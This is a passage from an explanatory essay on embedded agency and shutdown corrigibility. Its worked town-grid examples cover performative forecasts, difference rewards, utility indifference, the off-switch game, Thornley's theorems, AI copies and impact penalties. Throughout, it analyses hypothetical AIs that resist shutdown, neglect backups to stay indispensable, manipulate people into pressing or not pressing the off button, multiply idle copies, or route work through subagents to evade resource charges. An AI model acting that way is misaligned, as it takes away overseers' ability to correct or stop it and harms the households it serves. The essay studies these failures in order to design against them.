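A stranger obstacle is the "five-and-ten problem". An agent that cares only about money can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, and takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 pays more. Suppose it proved the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It would then take the $5, which would make the first half of the sentence true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false premise is true. So a proof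 of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove this about the sentence, it can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, it finds that proof and takes the $5.

An agent that can deduce its own behaviour has difficulty working out what would happen if it behaved differently. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it treats its own actions as free inputs.

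Wyeth and Hutter test the most direct repair, letting AIXI predict its own actions with the same method it uses to predict its observations. They show that in a very simple environment, where each reward copies the action before it, some sequences of actions prevent the predictor from ever fully learning the rule. The agent itself might never produce these worst-case sequences, so nobody knows whether it would do badly in practice. A standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment.

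They think more highly of "reflective" AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor built in 2015. It gives the agent and its candidate worlds access to an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random where a fixed answer would contradict itself. The candidate worlds can then include ones that contain the agent. The agent still needs unlimited computing power.

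*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, late 2025) builds on the reflective approach, though its agents are still idealised. They predict their own next action along with their next observation, using hypotheses about whole "universes" that include their own behaviour. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the predictions converge on the truth, even when several such agents are predicting one another. Each agent also treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which matters once an AI has copies.

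Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything passing between a finite agent and the rest of its world goes through the agent's input cells, the agent is in the same position as an ordinary decision-maker with a partial view of an environment that has infinitely many possible states. Emmy can therefore have a screen and controller, as Alexei does. They mark a boundary that information crosses, but both Emmy and what lies beyond that boundary are still parts of one world.

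The paper also proves that an agent's capacity limits its "interactivity", a measure of how complex its future behaviour can be while staying predictable from its past. Capacity used for complexity is not available for prediction. Interactivity would be an odd way to score the whole system, since it measures only the agent's own behaviour. An agent in such a world can include a rough model of itself in its model of the world, but it will miss some of its own effects. In the paper's experiments, deep nonlinear networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

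### Forecasts that move their own target

An AI that overlooks its own effects can do damage even if it never destroys itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

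Suppose the town's AI announces a forecast of each evening's electricity demand, and households that hear of a high peak put off their laundry. Demand in megawatts is then 150 minus half the forecast. Before the announcements began, demand was 150, so the AI forecasts 150 and sees 75. It uses that result as its next forecast and sees 112.5, then forecasts 112.5 and sees 93.75. Its errors are 75, 37.5 and 18.75, and they keep halving as the forecast approaches 100.

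A forecast of 100 produces a demand of 100. This forecast is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best forecast for the conditions it creates, so retraining on those conditions gives the same forecast again.

Retraining works here because households respond only weakly to the forecast. If demand were 200 minus the forecast, an AI that started at 110 would see demand of 90, forecast 90, see demand of 110, and keep alternating between the two. If demand were 250 minus 1.5 times the forecast, its errors would grow each day, from 25 to 37.5 to 56.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error is well-behaved and the outcome isn't too sensitive to the forecast. For squared error in this town, demand has to move by less than one megawatt for each megawatt change in the forecast. An AI that counted its announcement as a cause of demand could solve the equation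 and forecast 100 on the first day in all three cases.

Some targets have no stable forecast. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 without end.

Economists argued about such cases long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who held that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts influence outcomes and still match them on average. Perdomo shows how to find such forecasts efficiently by putting forecasts into use, observing what happens and adjusting, without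 prior knowledge of how people respond.

So learning from feedback can sometimes make up for an AI's absence from its own world model. But Perdomo also shows that forecasts made this way can match outcomes arbitrarily closely and still explain none of the variation in them. In the 1, 0, 1, 0 case, a forecaster could choose at random between one half and a number slightly below it. The event would then happen about half the time, as forecast, but the forecasts would be useless. Feedback also can't help with the anvil, because the first mistake would destroy the AI before it could learn from it.

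Forecasters who do account for their own influence can use it to steer the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With illustrative numbers, the chance might be 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is then stable, because it leads the coin to land heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188). The higher forecast is wrong, since the chance is then only about 77%, but it makes heads more likely and so makes the coin easier to predict. In the same way, an AI that is scored on accuracy and counts itself as a cause has a reason to make the town more predictable, whether or not the residents want that.

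### The demon's memory

Physics has an exact example of side effects that are missing from the score. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that guards a door between two halves of a box of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one side heats up and the other cools without anyone doing work. The gas's entropy, a measure of its disorder, falls. The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, so entropy must have risen somewhere else.

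In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule. The demon slides a partition into the box, notes which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition outwards like a piston. This yields up to kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Szilard argued that acquiring the information must produce at least as much entropy as the demon appears to remove.

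Rolf Landauer found in 1961 that erasing one bit of memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. In 1982 Charles Bennett applied this result to the demon. It can in principle measure without releasing heat, but it has to store what it learns, and it releases heat when it clears its memory for reuse.

Entropy changes are easy to track when a demon moves all the gas into one half of the box. The table gives the change per molecule in the best case for the demon.

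| | Gas | Demon's memory | Surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After sorting | −k ln 2 | +k ln 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After erasing the memory | −k ln 2 | 0 | at least +k ln 2 | at least 0 |

A score that covers only the gas shows the same gain in both rows, but the whole system doesn't have that gain in either. For a mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) at 300 kelvin, the heat left out of the score is at least 1.7 kilojoules. Measuring the heat as well would not be enough, because there is none to measure after sorting. At that point the disorder is in the demon's memory, and a demon with a large enough blank memory could delay erasing it, and so releasing the heat, for a very long time.

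The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in 1999 that arguments like Bennett's tend to assume the second law holds for the demon, and so can't be used to prove it. This is a serious objection if the argument is meant to defend the second law, but it matters less to someone who accepts the law and wants to know where the compensating increase in entropy occurs.

The earlier advice was to exclude the town AI's tidy memory from the score for order so that it didn't outweigh the grid. The demon complicates this advice, because excluding its memory hides all the disorder its work creates. A designer can avoid both mistakes by subtracting from the score any disorder that the AI's work creates, in its memory or elsewhere, and giving no credit for the order the AI already has.

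Landauer's bound is much too low to estimate how much energy a real AI uses. A machine that erased a million billion bits a second at the bound would use about 3 microwatts, and real computers use vastly more. For the town's AI, the relevant figure is its electricity use.

### The town next door

Suppose the AI can simulate more ways of routing power before it picks one. Its households gain 5 points a day from the better plans. But the extra computing draws power from a line shared with a neighbouring town, where people lose 8 points a day. The score covers only the AI's own town, so it rises from 1,000 to 1,005, while the two towns together are 3 points worse off.

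The result depends on where the cost lands and on whether the AI foresees it:

| Who bears the 8-point cost | Does the AI foresee it? | Change in score the AI forecasts | Its choice | Actual change, both towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbouring town | Makes no difference | +5 | Plans heavily | −3 |
| The AI's own households | Yes | −3 | Does not | 0 |
| The AI's own households | No | +5 | Plans heavily | −3 |

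None of these AIs counts itself as a beneficiary, but the one in the middle row still gets the right answer because cold homes lower its score. The mistake happens only when the score leaves out a harm or the AI fails to predict it. Otherwise, excluding the AI as a beneficiary doesn't hide any of the AI's effects on people. It would still hide any harm that heavy planning did to the AI itself, if the AI has welfare.

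For costs outside the boundary, the rule is:

*true change = recorded change − costs that land outside the boundary*

The AI makes the wrong choice whenever the recorded change is positive but smaller than the outside costs. Here the recorded change is 5 and the outside cost is 8.

An unforeseen loss inside the boundary lowers the score. The AI expects 1,005 and sees 997, which gives it a chance to learn, as the demand forecaster did. But if it plans most heavily on cold evenings, and its world model cannot represent its own computers, it will probably put the missing points down to the weather. A loss to the neighbours doesn't affect the score, which is 1,005 every day, as forecast, so the AI will find nothing to correct however much it learns about its score.

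Counting the AI as a beneficiary would not stop it from planning heavily. It runs under both plans, so giving it a benefit of 10 adds 10 to both scores and leaves their ranking unchanged. A difference reward would not help either, because it uses the same system boundary as the score it is calculated from. If that boundary includes the AI's own computers but not a subagent's, the AI can lower its recorded resource use by having the subagent do the planning.

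Two repairs do work in this case. The council could add the neighbours to the score, which changes the recorded result to −3, or it could subtract points for the power the AI uses. Any penalty above 5 points stops the heavy planning, while a penalty of 4 leaves a recorded gain of 1 and the AI carries on. If the council adds the neighbours, nobody has to guess the size of the harm in advance. But the score then depends on more things that the AI has to predict, and a finite AI will get some of them wrong.

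The council can also deduct too much for the AI's electricity use. Suppose the extra power comes entirely from the AI's own town, and its households lose only 3 points as a result. Heavy planning then produces a net gain of 2 points, so it is worth doing. If the council deducts another 3 points for the same electricity, it counts the loss twice. The recorded change becomes −1, and the AI rejects a plan that would have left the town better off overall.

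## Designs that model the AI without valuing it

The obvious compromise is for the AI to count its effects and the resources it uses, but not its own benefit. Such an AI would let the town's plain controller take over, but it would still have an instrumental reason to stay on when nobody else can run the grid. A workable design therefore has to leave the AI's own benefit out of the score and also deal with that instrumental reason.

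### Paying an agent for the difference it makes

In the 1990s David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and their colleagues at NASA looked for ways to reward the members of a large system so that each would raise the whole system's score. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, illustrate the difficulty with two routers, each with one packet of data to send. A shared link costs 1 in total if one packet uses it and 8 if both do. Each router also has a second link that costs 2. Acting independently, both routers pick the shared link, for a total cost of 8. If both had used their second links, the total would have been 4.

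The *difference reward* is a way to make each agent face the costs it causes:

*difference reward = G(z) − G(z with the agent's part fixed at a default)*

Here z is the state of everything in the system and G is the system score. This reward is also called wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film It's a Wonderful Life, in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. Suppose the default for a router is to send nothing. If one packet is already on the shared link, a second router that uses the link gets a penalty of 8 − 1 = 7, the amount its packet adds to the total. Sending the packet over its second link adds only 2, so the router uses that link instead, and the total falls from 8 to 3.

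Two properties, factoredness and learnability, make this reward attractive. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) call a system "factored" if a change to one agent alone raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises G. "Learnability" compares how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own choices with how strongly it responds to other agents' choices. Rewarding every agent with G itself makes a system factored, but in a large system that reward is hard to learn from.

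Suppose another machine runs the town's water pumps, and its performance moves the score between 900 and 1,100. The grid AI has a good plan that adds 20 points and a poor one that adds 5. If the AI's reward is the whole score, it may get 920 after the good plan and 1,105 after the poor one. The difference reward, measured against a default that adds nothing, is 20 for the good plan and 5 for the poor one, whatever the pumps do. Simulated agents also learn faster with the difference reward.

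The reason it is factored takes one line. Let *a* and *b* be two actions, *o* what everyone else does, *c* the default, and D the difference reward:

*D(a, o) − D(b, o) = [G(a, o) − G(c, o)] − [G(b, o) − G(c, o)] = G(a, o) − G(b, o)*

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as G does. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, note that this holds for any subtracted term that depends only on the other agents, so the choice of default doesn't affect the ranking. They make the agent's reward easier to learn from by subtracting the average of G over the agent's possible actions.

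This result means that a difference reward doesn't remove an AI's incentive to preserve itself, because subtracting the score without the agent leaves the agent's own term in G. Suppose the town's G includes 10 points for the AI, so that staying on scores 1,010 and making way for the plain controller scores 1,005. With a default score of 400, the difference rewards are 610 and 605, and the AI still refuses to make way. Another default would shift both rewards equally. The choice changes only if the AI's own term is deleted from G, which makes the rewards 600 and 605.

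Once the designers delete that term, the AI's reward is factored with respect to the households' points, but no longer with respect to a total that includes the AI's welfare.

The cancellation can also fail over time. Suppose the designers estimate "the score without the AI" as the score the town would get if the AI vanished today. With a working backup, households would still get 1,000 points, so the AI earns nothing. If the AI has let the backup rust, they would get 400, so it earns 600. Households get 1,000 points in both cases while the AI runs, so G is the same, but the AI has a reason to make itself indispensable.

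Wolpert and colleagues avoid this by fixing everything the agent affects, at every later time, as well as the agent itself. The resulting state need not be one that any course of events could produce, so designers don't have to simulate the town without the AI. In the example, the backup would have the same fixed condition in the subtracted term whether or not the AI neglected it. But Wolpert and colleagues expect learning to become much easier only when the fixed part is a small part of the system. An AI that runs a town's electricity affects almost everything in the town, and once the designers have fixed all of that, the AI is more or less learning from G again.

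### A formal condition for indifference

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, offers a test of whether an agent places any extra value on its own operation. Let U be the agent's utility, and let G now stand for how far the agent's goal has been achieved. For any two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running, the condition is:

*U(running) − U(not running) = G(running) − G(not running)*

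The town's households would get 1,000 points with the AI and 400 without it. If the AI's goal is the households' points, its utility must differ by exactly 600 between the two cases. An AI that counts 10 extra points for itself has a difference of 610, so it fails this requirement.

This calculation counts the consequences of shutdown as part of the difference between the two states. On a stricter reading, the households are equally warm in both states, so the right-hand side is zero and the condition requires only that running have no value in itself. On either reading, adding a separate term for the AI itself to the goal violates the condition.

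The condition permits instrumental self-preservation. Mao's example is an AI archivist whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge. It supports being replaced by a more capable successor, but it may resist a shutdown it considers unjustified, because the shutdown would set back its goal. "Indifference" is a misleading name for this behavior, at least when the AI is hard to replace.

The condition also takes the goal as given, so it does not rule out an agent whose goal already refers to the agent itself. Omohundro's chess robot, which is rewarded for its own wins, satisfies the condition if its utility is the number of games it has won. Designers still have to inspect the goal for hidden terms that refer to the agent.

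Mao claims much more than the definition supports, calling self-preservation the structural root of misalignment and arguing that an aligned superintelligence must be indifferent. The model for this indifference is the state of mind of people who no longer value their own continuation, without the suffering that usually causes it. To block instrumental self-preservation as well, Mao proposes that the AI should be unable to use its own continued existence as a variable in planning, but concedes that a capable AI could bring the variable back under another name, such as "task continuity". One suggested remedy is to ban every variable that rises and falls with the AI's operation. In the town, that would ban the households' points, which are 1,000 when the AI runs and 400 when it doesn't. A ban that strong would leave the AI, like AIXI, unable to predict what its own shutdown does to anyone.

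Mao would also reward the AI for being replaceable. Unless that reward counts as part of the goal, it violates the paper's own equation, this time by favouring shutdown.

The experiments only weakly support any of this. Mao scored text from language models on features such as references to the model's own future and language that protects its ego. The main experiment fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 passages that GPT-4o had written or adapted, many of them about accepting impermanence. The model's scores then moved in the predicted direction. But the main scoring method measures similarity to reference texts, some of which came from the same GPT-4o prompt as much of the training data, so the result shows little more than that the model learned to imitate its training prose.

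Scores for ego-protection and goal-attachment also fell in a control model trained on 500 passages about wanting to persist and grow, though this training should have raised them. The drops were roughly 40% and 56% as large as in the main experiment. Mao blames the scoring method for the goal-attachment result, since a simple count of explicit phrases about continuing did rise. The paper includes no test of whether the fine-tuned model resists shutdown less, and Mao accepts that no test of a model's outputs can distinguish real indifference from a preference the model has been trained to hide.

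### Compensating the AI for a pressed button

Another approach leaves the AI's goal alone and tries to make the AI indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what this would take. The AI should shut down if someone presses the switch, but have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should build subagents and successors only if they also obey the switch. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

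A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work well. If the town's AI expects 1,000 points from carrying on and gets 200 for shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it gets 2,000, it has a reason to make someone press it, perhaps by cutting off the power until the engineers give in. A reward of 1,000 would remove both incentives, but only until the AI's expected score changed.

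The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a payment that moves with those prospects, and Soares and colleagues analyse a variation on it. Let N be the score for normal operation and S a score for shutting down properly. In their variation:

*score = N, if nobody presses the button*

*score = S + f, if somebody does*

*f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)*

The AI's actions before the button is pressed can change both expectations, and therefore f. If the AI expects 1,000 points from normal operation and 50 from a proper shutdown, f is 950, and the AI expects 1,000 points whether or not the button is pressed. After the press, f no longer depends on the AI's actions, so the AI can gain only by raising S, which means shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI would not give up any amount of N just to change the chance of a press.

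The compensation also covers a term for the AI's own welfare. If N includes 10 points for that welfare, f restores them, so the AI has no terminal reason to protect itself from the button, even though it still counts as a beneficiary. In decisions that don't involve the button, the term works as before, for example when the AI divides scarce electricity between its own computers and the homes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the same idea to a change of job. A robot hands out wristbands at the door of a concert to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It loses a point if a human check shows that it got a wristband wrong, but those checks are rare, and it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it plans for both jobs together, it gives everyone a wristband, because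 this brings in an average of 0.99 points per customer against about 0.50 for judging people by their looks. The remedy is a correction at the moment the robot changes jobs:

*correction = (most it could still have earned under the old reward) − (what it expects to earn under the new one)*

This cancels whatever the robot stood to gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so it judges people by their looks at the door and serves whoever has a wristband at the bar.

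However, the correction is fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it, whereas Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires an AI that wants to keep its switch working even when it can modify itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest leaving a small part of the new reward uncancelled, which should make the correction more stable.

Soares and colleagues find more serious faults in the variation they analyse. Before anyone presses the button, the AI acts as if it were certain that nobody will. It therefore puts no value on being able to shut down well, and it won't accept even a trivial inconvenience to keep the machines it builds stoppable. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids this last failure but still leads an AI to act as if it had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles.

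Under the variation, the AI may also try to "manage the news" by having the button pressed after bad outcomes. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An AI that just watches the coin expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so "expected N if nobody presses" would be 10. Since the compensation would raise the tails case to 10 as well, the AI builds the arm. With more at stake, an AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

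One possible repair is to calculate what N would be if something outside the situation held the button unpressed. The coin would still land tails half the time, so an AI that judged its actions this way would expect 5 with or without the arm. Soares and colleagues mention counterfactual reasoning as a direction for later work. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar approach for the concert robot, making the bar reward depend on whether a customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. They add that this version is unsuitable where people want to control the agent through their actual actions, as they do with an off switch.

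Soares and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler approach of penalising the AI for tampering with the button. If an AI has a reason to resist its programmers and is penalised for the forms of resistance they thought of, it has a reason to search for others. They compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They also doubt that a proper shutdown is easy to define. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it immediately let go of the cranks and cranes, and dismantling the building might take days.

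*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes instead to give the AI the final goal of being shut down, in effect a negative own term. An AI that worked out how to escape human control would then switch itself off, so its shutdown would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. The proposal works like the fixed payment of 2,000 and invites the same objection, that the AI has an incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious, partly because an AI that can reach its own button will press it.

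### A reason to let people decide

Russell's proposed machine would serve human preferences, place no intrinsic value on its own existence, and start out uncertain what those preferences are. Russell intends the uncertainty to weaken the machine's instrumental reason to guard its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, analyses what the uncertainty adds. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving a person free to switch it off.

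Suppose the town's AI thinks there is a 60% chance that households will gain 20 points from its plan and a 40% chance that they will lose 20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the council knows whether the plan is good, it will allow a good plan and switch the AI off if the plan is bad, so waiting for the council is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The AI therefore expects 8 more points from leaving its off switch alone than from acting at once, because it would learn from a press that the plan was bad.

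In general, if *u* is the unknown value of the action:

*advantage of waiting = average of (the larger of u and 0) − the larger of (average u) and 0*

This is never negative when the person decides correctly. It is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, and zero when the AI is sure.

The result weakens if the council makes mistakes. If it picks wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 12 − 20*e*, so the AI waits only if the council errs less than 40% of the time. An AI that is 95% sure of the plan would wait only if the council erred less than 5% of the time. So the incentive to defer shrinks as the AI learns what people want, and it shrinks just as much if the AI becomes confident but is wrong.

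Giving the AI points for staying on also weakens its incentive to wait. If it gets 10 points, acting is worth 14 and waiting for an infallible council is worth 18, so the advantage of waiting is half what it would be without those points. If staying on were worth more than 20 points, the AI would not wait.

Soares and colleagues raise a deeper problem, with an example they admit is too simple. Programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. Uncertainty makes an AI defer on the questions its designers left open, but gives it no reason to let them change the rule for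 answering those questions if they got that rule wrong.

### What Thornley's theorems leave open

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard. They suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so sets back their other aims. According to the third theorem, more patient agents, meaning those that give more weight to the future, will sacrifice more to influence the button.

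Part of the difficulty comes from a common assumption about preferences called completeness, which says that an agent either prefers one of two outcomes or is indifferent between them. Suppose the town's AI prefers a day of running the grid at 1,000 points to a day at 990, as any useful AI would. It can't be indifferent between being off and both of these days. If it values being off as much as the 1,000-point day, it must prefer being off to the 990-point day, and if it values being off only as much as the 990-point day, it must prefer the 1,000-point day to being off. The AI will therefore sometimes have a reason to interfere with the button. Armstrong's compensation avoids this by changing the value of being off whenever the AI's prospects change.

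Thornley himself suggests giving up completeness, so that an AI could have preferences between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between courses of different lengths. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent, because a small improvement to one option would make an indifferent agent prefer it. Someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose after one of them offers an extra $10 a year. Such an AI could compare 1,000 points with 990 on a day when it runs, without ranking either against being off.

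The AI still has to act when it doesn't know how long it will run. In later work, Thornley proposes that it should choose as if its actions couldn't change how likely it is to run for any given length of time. If blocking the button leaves the households 5 points worse off however long the AI runs, the AI has no reason to block it. The AI can still repair a power line when the benefits won't outweigh the downsides until next week, because it gives some weight to the possibility that it will still be running then.

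This rule seems vulnerable to the coin problem, at least if the AI averages over the cases in which it runs for a given length of time. Suppose people press the button half the time whatever the coin shows, the AI gives equal weight to a press and no press, and the coin's points count in both cases. Without the arm, the AI expects 5 points whether or not someone presses the button. With the arm, the button is pressed after every tails and half of the heads, so the AI expects about 3.3 points if it is pressed and 10 if it isn't. Weighting these equally gives about 6.7, so the AI builds the arm. Judging each case as if an outside force had set the button would avoid this, but the AI would then need a sound way to reason about things that didn't happen. The five-and-ten problem shows how hard that is for an agent that is part of its own world.

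It is also unclear how to train a capable AI to have preferences with gaps. Thornley and colleagues have trained small simulated agents to choose more or less at random between running for a short time and a long time, while still doing well at whichever they choose. Those agents operated in simple grids and could not build other agents.

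## Copies, subagents and successors

Thornley's simulated agents could not build other agents, but a capable AI could. The town's AI might start a second copy of itself, write a subagent to manage the substations, or train the successor that takes over its job. The rules described so far, which charge the AI for electricity, give it 10 points for running, or require it to obey an off switch, all refer to "the AI". Designers have to decide what counts as the AI before they can apply any of these rules to a copy or a subagent.

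### Five possible definitions

The obvious test of whether two systems are the same AI is whether they have the same code or weights. This test counts a second copy of the town's AI as the same AI, which seems right. But it also counts an AI as new after every security patch, so an AI could get round a limit on its own electricity by changing one weight in each copy. The test also counts systems that work against each other as the same AI. For example, a company could run one language model as the council's grid manager and, with different instructions, as the sales agent that negotiates the price of power with the council.

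Under the *same running process* test, the manager and the sales agent are separate. The test also implies that any power cut ends the AI and that a different AI takes over when the computers restart. A subagent on another machine is not part of the AI under this test, however closely it follows the AI's orders.

*Causal descent* covers whatever the AI makes and whatever those things make in turn. This includes the patched copy and the subagent, but also a spreadsheet the AI wrote, the plain controller if the AI designed it, and perhaps an engineer who learned the job from the AI. Yet it excludes an identical copy that the manufacturer installs across the road.

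The *same objective* test doesn't depend on history or hardware. Two AIs from rival companies would count as one if both maximise household points, and a council official with the same aim might count too. Two exact copies can fail the test, though. Suppose each copy's objective has an own term that refers to "me", and the council must switch one of them off. Each copy scores its own survival 10 points above the other's, so they rank the two outcomes in opposite orders.

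Under *same role*, the AI is whatever runs the grid. The plain controller would then get 10 points for welfare it presumably doesn't have, while the retired AI on its isolated computer would get nothing.

A designer can use different definitions for different purposes. Causal descent seems the best of the five for assigning costs to the AI, because its mistakes there do little harm. Nobody suffers if the AI is also charged for the electricity its spreadsheet uses. The same mistake would do more harm in a list of beneficiaries, since an AI that got 10 points for each spreadsheet would create a great many of them. That list should depend on which running processes have welfare, regardless of who built them or what job they do.

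### What a copy is worth

Suppose each copy of the town's AI does no useful work, and the electricity it uses leaves households 4 points a day worse off. Whether the AI makes copies then depends on who counts as a beneficiary.

| Who counts, besides the households | Change in score from one copy | Does the AI copy itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and every copy | 10 − 4 = +6 | Yes |
| No AI | −4 | No |
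| Every AI except the original | 10 − 4 = +6 | Yes |
| The original only | −4 | No |
| The AI and its copies, sharing a fixed 10 points | −4 | No |

When every copy counts, the AI keeps copying itself until another copy would take as many points from households as it adds. If each copy adds 10 points, and the first takes 4 from households, the second 5, the third 6 and so on, the sixth still raises the score by 1 but the seventh adds nothing. Making six copies raises the score from 1,010 to 1,031 and reduces households' points from 1,000 to 961.

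Designers who want to delete the AI's own term could easily make the mistake of excluding only the original installation while keeping a general rule that AI welfare counts. Making one copy would then bring back the gain of 6. The AI could also load a copy onto its own computers and delete itself. This would raise the score by 10 without making anyone else worse off, because the copy counts and the original didn't. The exception therefore gives the AI a terminal reason to replace itself with a copy.

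Excluding every AI as a beneficiary doesn't stop copying, and it shouldn't. A copy that watches for storm damage overnight and saves households 7 points is worth 3 points after subtracting 4 for its electricity, so the AI has an instrumental reason to make it. If copies also counted as beneficiaries, this copy would be worth 13 points, but the AI would also make idle copies.

Maximising the average score discourages an AI from making idle copies of itself, even when every copy is included in the average. With 100 households and one AI at 10 points each, the average is 10. Adding a copy that scores 10 points but takes 4 from the households lowers the average to about 9.96.

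The shared 10 points look like a good compromise, but designers would still need to define the family that shares them. The rule also undercounts the copies' welfare unless a second copy has no welfare of its own.

### Whether identical copies have separate welfare

Philosophers disagree about this last question. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defends "Duplication", the view that two brains in identical states have two streams of experience, against "Unification", the view that they have only one.

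Bostrom's first argument is ethical. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so suffering is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible human brain state already exists somewhere. Unification would then mean that nobody can cause or prevent any pain.

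He also argues that Unification would undermine science. The cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a vast universe, most observers who measure it get that answer, but a few get 3.1 because of errors. A reading of 2.7 is evidence for that temperature because such readings are more common when the temperature is 2.7. If identical experiences count only once, the two readings are equally common whatever the temperature is, so a measurement provides no evidence of the temperature.

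Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, takes the other side. He imagines you and your duplicate lying unconscious next to each other while surgeons exchange your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you apparently have. Zuboff concludes that one person occupies both bodies throughout and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom, replying to a version of this argument, says that two identical streams exist the whole time, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains swapped places or only their material did.

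The dispute matters less to the town than it first appears, because Unification merges only experiences that are exactly alike, and copies that do different jobs would have different experiences anyway. If Unification is true, two copies running identically earn 10 points between them, so making the second is a loss of 4. As soon as one copy reads a different substation's meter, there are two experiences, and making the second is a gain of 6.

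Deciding how many copies exist is harder. Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines dividing such a computer in two by splitting each wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation and then moving the halves apart. In his view, a second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond separately if it received different inputs. Paired components whose outputs merge again after every operation don't produce a second stream. He also argues that unreliable components can produce a fractional number of experiences.

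Engineers often run two machines in lockstep so that one can take over if the other fails. On Bostrom's account, the town's AI could earn another 10 points by insulating its own circuits from each other, without changing what it does for the town.

Two experiences also may not be worth twice as much as one. A commenter under *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether people's preferences about copies come from a belief in Unification or from a separate ethical view that a second identical stream adds less value. In the town, a duplicate whose welfare has weight *w* adds 10*w* − 4 points, so the AI makes it only if *w* is above 40%.

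### A penalty on the AI's own power

Charging an AI for everything it makes requires someone to keep track of what it has made. Impact penalties avoid that by measuring how far the AI has moved the world, or its own power, from a baseline. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose one called *attainable utility preservation*. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which the AI doesn't have to pursue. Each action then costs the AI points according to how much it changes the AI's ability to achieve those goals:

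*penalty = sum, over the auxiliary goals, of the absolute difference between (best score the AI could get after the action) and (best score it could get after doing nothing for one step)*

*adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ (sum of the best scores after doing nothing)*

The number λ sets how cautious the AI is. Suppose the auxiliary goals are a full reservoir and a good tram service. If the town's AI does nothing this hour, it could later score 40 on the first and 60 on the second. Diverting the river would change these scores to 10 and 70. The penalty adds the sizes of the two changes, 30 + 10 = 40, and divides by the original total of 100 to give 0.4. With λ at 50, the plan loses 50 × 0.4 = 20 points, so the AI carries it out only if households gain more than 20 points.

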